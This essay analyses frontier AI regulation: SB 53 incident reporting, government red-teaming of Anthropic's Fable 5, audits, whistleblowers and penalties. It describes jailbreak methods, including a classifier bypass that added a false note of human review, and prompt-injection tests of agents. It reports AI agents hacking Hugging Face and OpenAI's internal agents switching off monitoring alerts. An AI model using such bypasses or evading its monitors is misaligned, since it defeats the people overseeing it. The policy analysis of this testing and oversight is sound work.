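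Even the shortest of these deadlines would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents took more than 17,000 actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion itself. SB 53's incident section does not require anyone to warn a victim, even though a company that knows whose agents attacked it can search its systems for damage much more effectively.

### Confidentiality and the use of reports

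Developers have good reasons to want their reports kept confidential. A candid report might describe an unrepaired flaw or reveal how a company trains its models, and a company that expects its report to be made public will write as little as it can. But Arnold and Llerena point out that much of the useful analysis of the Hugging Face break-in came from outsiders working from public facts. Those outsiders could not have done this work if the only account had been a confidential state filing.

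As a compromise, California requires Cal OES to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because so few companies train models above the threshold. A sentence about agents that broke into another firm's servers would identify OpenAI, so Cal OES may have to leave out the details that would help other developers. A public summary of each serious incident, with the technical account kept confidential, would be more useful.

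Confidential reports can still circulate within government. Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Sharing matters because a state emergency office is poorly placed to judge a national security threat. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, and cite Illinois as a state where such information might not be passed on. They also want the United States to exchange information with the EU, which Article 78 of the AI Act permits if the two sides agree on confidentiality.

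Moran's bill would require the Commerce Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It would also exempt the reports from public disclosure, bar courts from admitting them as evidence against the developer, and bar federal, state and local governments from using their contents to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Agencies could still use the reports to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty.

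The protection would encourage frank reporting, and a developer would remain liable for anything the authorities could establish independently. Independence could be hard to prove if the company's report was the first sign of an incident, because a prosecutor who later subpoenaed the company's logs would have to show that the investigation had not started from the report.

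## Red-teaming and government testing before release

A developer can report only the risks that someone has looked for. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their red-teaming results, the EU requires them to do the testing, and California requires them to disclose what testing they did. None of the three sets an official score that a model must reach before release.

### Three legal approaches

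Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Its examples of flaws included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. The reporting duty was narrower and centred on the four dangers described earlier. A company also had to describe what it had done to improve the results, but it could still sell a model that failed every test once it had reported the failures. Until the government issued testing guidance, a company that ran no tests had no results to report.

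Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Signatories of the Code of Practice also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often, because few people are qualified to test for biological weapons risks.

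The Code also comes closest to setting a pass mark. Signatories set a limit on acceptable risk in advance and agree not to release a model that exceeds it. Because each company sets its own limit, two companies could get the same test results and make opposite decisions about release.

California's SB 53 does not define red-teaming. A large developer that tested its model for a single afternoon could comply by accurately describing that testing, provided it had not committed to more in its safety framework.

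| | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Report red-teaming results to the federal government | Test the model and document the tests | Publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Risk areas | Biological weapons, software exploitation, influence on real or virtual events, self-copying | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Catastrophic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
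| Outside testers | Optional | Expected of signatories, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose their role |
| After a bad result | Report it | Reduce the risk to the level the developer has defined as acceptable | Follow the developer's own framework |

### An exercise from start to finish

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A dispute with the government over Fable's safeguards led the company to publish an unusual amount about how it tests them.

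A red-teaming exercise begins by setting its scope, including what counts as a failure. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Ransomware is prohibited, and writing exploits is "high-risk dual use", meaning that both attackers and defenders do it. Finding flaws that other models can already find is low-risk, and debugging is benign. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor requests and answers, should block everything in the top two categories. They also block much of the low-risk category as a safety margin, so a tester can get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous.

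The developer then decides how much access to give the testers.

| Access | What testers can do | What they still can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Try anything an ordinary user could try | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| Programming interface with raised limits | Run thousands of automated attempts and connect the model to tools | Often, whether the model or a separate filter blocked a request |
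| Individual safeguards switched off | Find out which layer stops an attack and how well the others work alone | What the model could do without its safety training |
| Helpful-only version | Measure dangerous abilities without refusals getting in the way | How well the released product resists attack |
| The model's written reasoning | Look for signs that it recognises a test or is holding back | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
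| The weights | Train the model further, as a thief could, and study its internal workings | How filters outside the model would perform |

A thorough exercise needs several of these levels of access. If testers have only the public interface and fail to get instructions for an attack, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards worked. The difference matters if someone later steals the weights, because the filters don't come with them.

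The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic itself tested Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says they spent thousands of hours in total on its safeguards. Twelve people could do about 2,000 hours of testing in a month. Anthropic also had to consider its hundreds of millions of users. If one in 10,000 of 100 million users spent an hour trying to break the safeguards, that would add up to 10,000 hours.

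During that time, the testers try to elicit the behaviour they are looking for by rephrasing requests, splitting them into innocent-looking parts, putting them into code, and using software to search for wordings that work. They most want to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. None of Fable's testers had found one by the time of the dispute.

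Testers record the exact prompts, the number of attempts and the output so that the developer can reproduce the problem. They also need a way to grade its severity. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for cyber jailbreaks, with each level several times as serious as the one below. A finding gets points for how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it gets a 0 regardless of the other factors. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it.

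Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when in the example no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it also lowers a jailbreak's score whenever a competitor releases a more dangerous model. Anthropic avoided this problem in its threshold for novel weapons by comparing models with the AI of 2023.

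The dispute arose from a finding by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. By that account, the finding would score 0 on Anthropic's scale. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a far more serious workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Amazon refused to discuss what it had told officials, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which account is right.

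Anthropic's fix was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so retesting should measure both effects. The last step is the report. Readers should check how much access the testers had, how long they spent and which attacks succeeded, as well as the overall verdict.

### The government testers

The main American testing body, CAISI, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which gave it access to major models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, but its job stayed mostly the same, according to FedScoop. Its agreements now cover five companies, but CAISI cannot force a company to submit a model. In June 2026 the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for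 review too (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

CAISI has since lost some of its public role. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from that month, said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

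The centre still works on testing methods. On 24 November it used NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to request comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, or how much a model improves a person's performance at a task.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, also depends on developers' cooperation. American companies have given it access well beyond the public interface. When it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, unpublished details of the safeguards and the reasoning of the internal safety monitors.

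### The 30-day window

Executive Order 14409 also lets developers show officials a covered frontier model before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it. This early access is voluntary and lasts 30 days at most. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that offers a week is still within the order's terms. By contrast, the Secure AI Act would set a minimum of 21 days.

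Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and met companies to discuss it on 4 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Unlike the benchmarks, the framework is not classified, but the White House hadn't released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, and it was still unpublished in October. Outsiders therefore don't know how long the government usually gets to test a model, what kind of access it has, or what it does when a test goes badly.

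There is also no public list of participants. OpenAI promised in June to take part, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026). Anthropic has pledged early access to its models and their safeguards, and has offered computing power for the government's tests and staff to work alongside its evaluators. This help should improve the tests, but it also makes the evaluators dependent on the company they are evaluating.

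According to the White House text, officials can designate a model, share their assessment with its developer, and help choose which partners get it first. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to vulnerable software. If testing a model reveals a flaw in a hospital's systems, the hospital may receive a patch before attackers have access to the model.

Officials can't use the order to stop a release, because it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. But ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to take a model off the market.

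### How Fable 5 left the market

Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to release it, according to a person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Since the company couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

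The letter relied partly on a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies. The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

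On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available again the next day, after nearly three weeks. The export control official Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

On the day the department made its exception for Mythos 5, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Compliance was voluntary, but the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Earlier in June, the law firm Ropes & Gray had warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the order's voluntary terms. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) went further, describing the export controls as effectively a licensing regime.

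### What government tests have found

In autumn 2025, CAISI published one of its most detailed evaluations, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one set of tests, the models worked as agents in a simulated environment and encountered malicious instructions, for example to send phishing emails or steal a user's login details. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, and the American models complied with 8%.

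CAISI could run these tests without DeepSeek's cooperation because the company publishes its weights. But CAISI could test the models only after release, and it reported no fixes by DeepSeek. The large gaps between DeepSeek's models and the American ones are good evidence about resistance to common attacks, but they don't show how well the American models would have resisted a patient expert.

That year, OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and completes tasks for its user, and CAISI attacked it again after release. CAISI found two new security flaws. OpenAI first thought that other defences made the flaws useless to attackers, but CAISI combined the flaws with an attack that took over the agent's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on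 other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The UK institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards, and OpenAI changed some of its software, policy enforcement and classifier training. Testers from the two governments also bypassed early versions of Anthropic's classifiers. One method added a false note that a human had already reviewed the request. Another disguised harmful requests so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the individual vulnerability.

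Safeguards have become more resistant to this kind of attack. In December 2025 the UK institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model. On the newer one they needed more than seven hours, which is about forty times as long but still only about a day's work.

There is much less public evidence about CAISI's retest of Fable 5. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* presented this as the researchers' own description. CAISI was under instructions not to publish reports, so the public has Anthropic's summary of the test but not the number of attacks, their success rate or the time allowed. The summary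 also makes the government's conduct hard to understand, because it praises the old safeguards, whose weakness had supposedly justified taking Fable off the market.

### Are the tests too weak?

Thirty days is a short time to look for dangers that nobody has seen before. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, notes in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching conclusions in the time companies gave them. Officials will also want to use the model to find flaws in their own systems during the same 30 days. A month is enough for many automated hacking tests, but an uplift study requires recruiting people and comparing their work with and without the model, which can easily take longer.

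A common objection is that delay also hurts defenders, who need the new model to find flaws in their systems before someone else does. That is a good reason not to hold every model for three months, but a weaker reason to start testing late, because developers can approach the government while a model is still in development. Evaluators could then build their tests on an early version and use the final month to test the finished one.

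A developer that chooses its own testers can choose lenient ones. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside evaluators the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of CAISI and the UK institute, but an evaluator that wants another contract does have a reason to be lenient. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and these auditors could face the same pressure. Amazon's conduct suggests that a tester with its own money and reputation will report a problem even when the developer would rather it didn't.

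Bearman would let qualified third parties into the government's process, partly because officials alone may not keep up with the number of new models. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that its proposal for federally funded research centres would take extra time and resources, but considers this manageable. Developers have a better objection, which is that every additional organisation with a helpful-only version of a dangerous model is another place from which someone could steal it. It therefore makes sense to approve a few testers and give them deep access.

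Secrecy is harder to justify for the standards themselves. The physicist Jake Taylor, who set up CAISI, argues for public, interpretable safety benchmarks in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), which he wrote after several companies' models had hacked outsiders during tests. The government could keep its test tasks secret and still publish the kinds of attack it tried, the access it had and how often the attacks worked, as CAISI did with DeepSeek.

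The lack of a pass mark was the most damaging problem in the case of Fable 5. No one had agreed beforehand how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model, so Anthropic and the administration argued about it after the release. Anthropic believes that no developer can yet prevent narrow jailbreaks, so banning every model that has one would halt all new frontier releases. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

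A workable pass mark would have to tolerate small failures. The government might, for example, require a developer to fix any jailbreak in the top two levels of a scale like Anthropic's before release, and let it fix the others afterwards. Someone other than the companies being graded would have to own the scale. It would also need a fixed set of tools for comparison, so that a finding wasn't rated harmless just because other models had caught up. Developers would still learn to aim for the mark, but they would know what it was before launch.

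Even a good test before release would miss models that a company keeps to itself. The 30-day window ends when a developer shares a model with partners, so it may never start for a model the developer doesn't plan to share. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased and being tested at the time. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the benchmarking to include unreleased models, which companies may keep for their own AI research. The order also focuses on cyber ability and leaves out biological weapons, which Executive Order 14110 covered.

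## Checking compliance and enforcing the rules

A developer's safety framework may commit it to keeping model weights on isolated servers and to delaying a launch if a biology test goes badly. The developer also writes the public reports on whether it kept those commitments. To check the reports, someone has to obtain the company's records, send in an outsider, hear from an employee, or notice that the published documents don't match what the company did.

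### Demanding documents

The EU has the strongest powers to inspect AI developers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from a developer and obtain access to its models for evaluation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. The AI Act also allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers, so a developer that sends only flattering documents risks a fine.

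The Office prefers to start by talking to developers. They had to comply for a year before the enforcement powers began, and the European Commission used that year to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The Office intends to continue these dialogues and to use its formal powers if they fail. Engineers may speak more freely in a dialogue than in a formal investigation, but outsiders can't see what the Office asked for or what it let pass.

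California's SB 53 directs reports to the state's emergency office, Cal OES, but doesn't let it inspect the records behind them. Attorney General Rob Bonta has had to use his general powers instead. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Alabama has no frontier AI law, but its attorney general had already issued a subpoena over the same incident, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

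States can therefore get documents without a special AI statute. But both subpoenas followed a break-in that the victim had made public, and an attorney general has little reason to subpoena a company that has no apparent problems.

### Outside audits

An audit can find a problem before it causes an accident. Unlike the outside evaluators described earlier, who test a model, an auditor checks the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines the job as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. An auditor might compare the framework's rules on protecting model weights with the server logs, then interview the staff who approved a release. Records of how the company divided its compute would also help show whether it had mislabeled a training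 run as an experiment.

"Audited" can mean very different things, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
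| AAL-3 | The auditor takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

No audit available today can therefore rule out that a developer is deceiving its auditor. The lower levels are still useful, because a company can break its commitments through haste or confusion, and an auditor who reads the records has a good chance of noticing. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might get more work if governments took their advice. The levels make sense regardless, but this is a reason to be somewhat cautious about how fast they want the sector to grow.

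Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

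Existing and proposed laws mostly require compliance checks only once a year. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to check whether they follow their own frameworks, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. New York dropped a similar requirement from its RAISE Act before the act became final, as California had done with SB 53. A company with a weak framework could pass the Illinois audit as long as it followed that framework.

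The proposed FRONTIER Act would add a check on the quality of the framework. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would undergo an annual compliance audit and publish a redacted report of it. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary. The IVO could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

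The IVO would have to judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". This is a strange question to give a contractor, because it calls for a political judgement. An engineer can test whether a filter blocks requests for nerve agents, but testing can't settle whether faster drug discovery is worth a small chance of thousands of deaths, so two honest organisations could disagree about the same evidence.

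PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the companies building the most advanced models. On-site auditors would notice changes sooner than auditors who visit once a year, but after a few years they might also come to see things the company's way.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that the company chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator who wants another contract. The problem is worse in frontier AI than in ordinary accounting because there are few clients. An auditor with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one left over an unfavorable audit. A developer could also ask several auditors how they would interpret an ambiguous clause in its framework, then hire the one with the most lenient reading.

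Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and standardising the terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable verdict. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke the accreditation of an auditor that did poor work. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

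They also propose a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. This would be hard to manage in such a small field. Since working on the Carnegie report on SB 53, one of Ziosi's co-writers has moved to Anthropic and another to Cal OES, while a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Long cooling-off periods would keep auditors independent but exclude many of the people who understand the work.

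Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would risk losing its licence by being lenient. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates spending and programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. But the developer would still "retain" its IVO, which suggests that it would choose and pay the IVO itself.

A regulator could instead charge every covered developer a fee and assign the auditors itself. Developers would still fund the system, but no auditor would have to please a particular developer to get work. The EU's AI Office can already separate the evaluator from the developer in this way by commissioning evaluations.

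### Whistleblowers

Employees may know things that aren't in the documents an auditor reads, such as that a manager cut a test short when the early results looked bad. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing such information or using contracts to stop them. The protection applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees can make protected disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have the power to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

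These whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who is eligible. "Illusion" is too strong for members of a safety team, who clearly qualify, but an engineer who maintains the data centre and happens to find evidence that someone copied the model weights might not be protected.

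California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who reports a violation of the law to the authorities. It does much less for an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. There could be many such dangers in frontier AI, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety.

The EU's general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors as well as employees, applies to reports of AI Act breaches. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors included whistleblower protections in their earlier discussion draft but left them out of the bill. An employee could still report a problem to the Under Secretary, but the bill itself would not stop the company from firing them for it.

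### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can sometimes check compliance by comparing a company's promises with its releases. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused the company of breaking SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

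OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that fails to keep a voluntary commitment in its framework can violate the law.

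OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

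The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI published its interpretation in the model's safety report, when the stricter reading would have been an obstacle. It could easily have amended its framework openly instead. A court might still hesitate to penalise a company for one reading of a vague sentence, although SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover failing to follow a framework.

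The case against OpenAI has another gap, because nobody outside the company has shown that GPT-5.3-Codex took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it was not among the three models that Epoch AI listed above that threshold in May. OpenAI did not make this argument in the response Nolan reports.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and there is still no public finding. The Midas Project needed only published documents to make its complaint, which is a point in favour of SB 53's publication duties. But this method works only when a company describes its safeguards honestly. If OpenAI had falsely reported that the safeguards were in place, the Midas Project would have found nothing wrong by comparing the documents.

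### Taking a developer to court

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to all businesses, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). It wants civil penalties and changes to the company's practices. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants it to give up profits from the allegedly risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

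Neither account mentions a claim under SB 53, which is unsurprising because Cal OES had already said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California made a mistake by adopting this narrower law instead of his earlier bill.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the incident. Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. The state is entitled to use these disclosures, but other developers will have noticed that publishing such findings can give a state evidence to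 use against them in court.

General laws let a state act on conduct that its AI law doesn't cover. But a judge has to decide, after the event, which safeguards OpenAI should have had, whereas a frontier AI law could have specified them in advance.

### Penalties and powers compared

State attorneys general enforce the California, New York and Illinois laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* compare their penalties, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' enforcement mechanisms as nearly identical.

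| Law | Maximum civil penalty | Independent check on the developer | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None required | None |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None required | None |
| SB 315 | Enforcement nearly identical to the other two states' | Annual audit of large developers from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Evaluations by the AI Office or experts it appoints | The AI Office can require fixes and, in serious cases, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
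| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order | Annual audit of large developers; a licensed IVO for very large ones | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model |

The rich company in the earlier example has $40 billion in annual revenue. If it trained a model above California's threshold and then broke SB 53 once, the maximum fine would be $1 million, which is 0.0025% of that revenue, or about 13 minutes' worth. For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, barely enough for SB 53 to count it as large, the maximum would be 0.2%. The EU could fine the rich company up to $1.2 billion.

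The size of the penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer that ignores its framework for a month has committed one violation or thirty. The FRONTIER Act would count each day separately, so a year-long violation could cost the rich company $365 million, or about 0.9% of its revenue.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed much larger fines, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Since the bill covered only models that cost at least $100 million to train, the maximum fine would have been at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

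The start-up in the example, by contrast, could skip its transparency report without risking a fine under SB 53, because the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. In the EU, its maximum fine would be €15 million, about half of what it earned last year.

Unlike a fine, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop a dangerous model from running. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for a renewable 90 days on a full written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic had no such hearing when the Commerce Department's export controls took Fable 5 off the market. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict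 a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though officials could still try to use export controls by citing a different reason.

### "Trust but verify" and the record so far

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani and colleagues, described the approach that SB 53 later followed. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and public bodies then check the companies' claims.

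Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" to enforce it. The group also points out that a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks, or abandon a commitment by publishing a new version. It still calls the law a good first step for California, whose legislature can amend it in any year. It worries most that Congress might copy SB 53 into a federal law and then take years to correct it.

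Defenders of SB 53 reply that the law is supposed to be incomplete. Ziosi's Carnegie report describes a dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws later. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

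The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the Carnegie report also calls for California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The defenders' argument has merit, but it depends on the quality of the evidence. If nobody checks a company's account of its own safeguards, legislators learn mainly what the company chose to disclose.

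So far, the most useful evidence has come from outside SB 53's reporting system. Lawmakers learned about the Hugging Face break-in from the victim, OpenAI's announcement and outside researchers. The incident changed at least one important position. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

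There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 or of an AI Office fine against a developer of general-purpose models, which could mean that developers are complying or that nobody has looked closely enough. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code of Practice and are implementing it, but implementation is harder to confirm than signing. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised yearly information about whistleblower reports, which may give the first official indication of how often employees think their companies are breaking the rules.

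## Revising thresholds as training methods improve

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date. More models cross it as developers spend more on training, including some that are no longer among the most capable. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so some of those models fall below the threshold. If a regulator raises the threshold to exclude the less capable models, more of the capable ones fall below it too.

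Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's largest training run grew at that rate from 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, it would exceed 10^26 FLOP after two years, and the American state laws would apply. The developer would be no closer to the frontier if its competitors' training runs had grown just as fast.

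### How quickly the same ability gets cheaper

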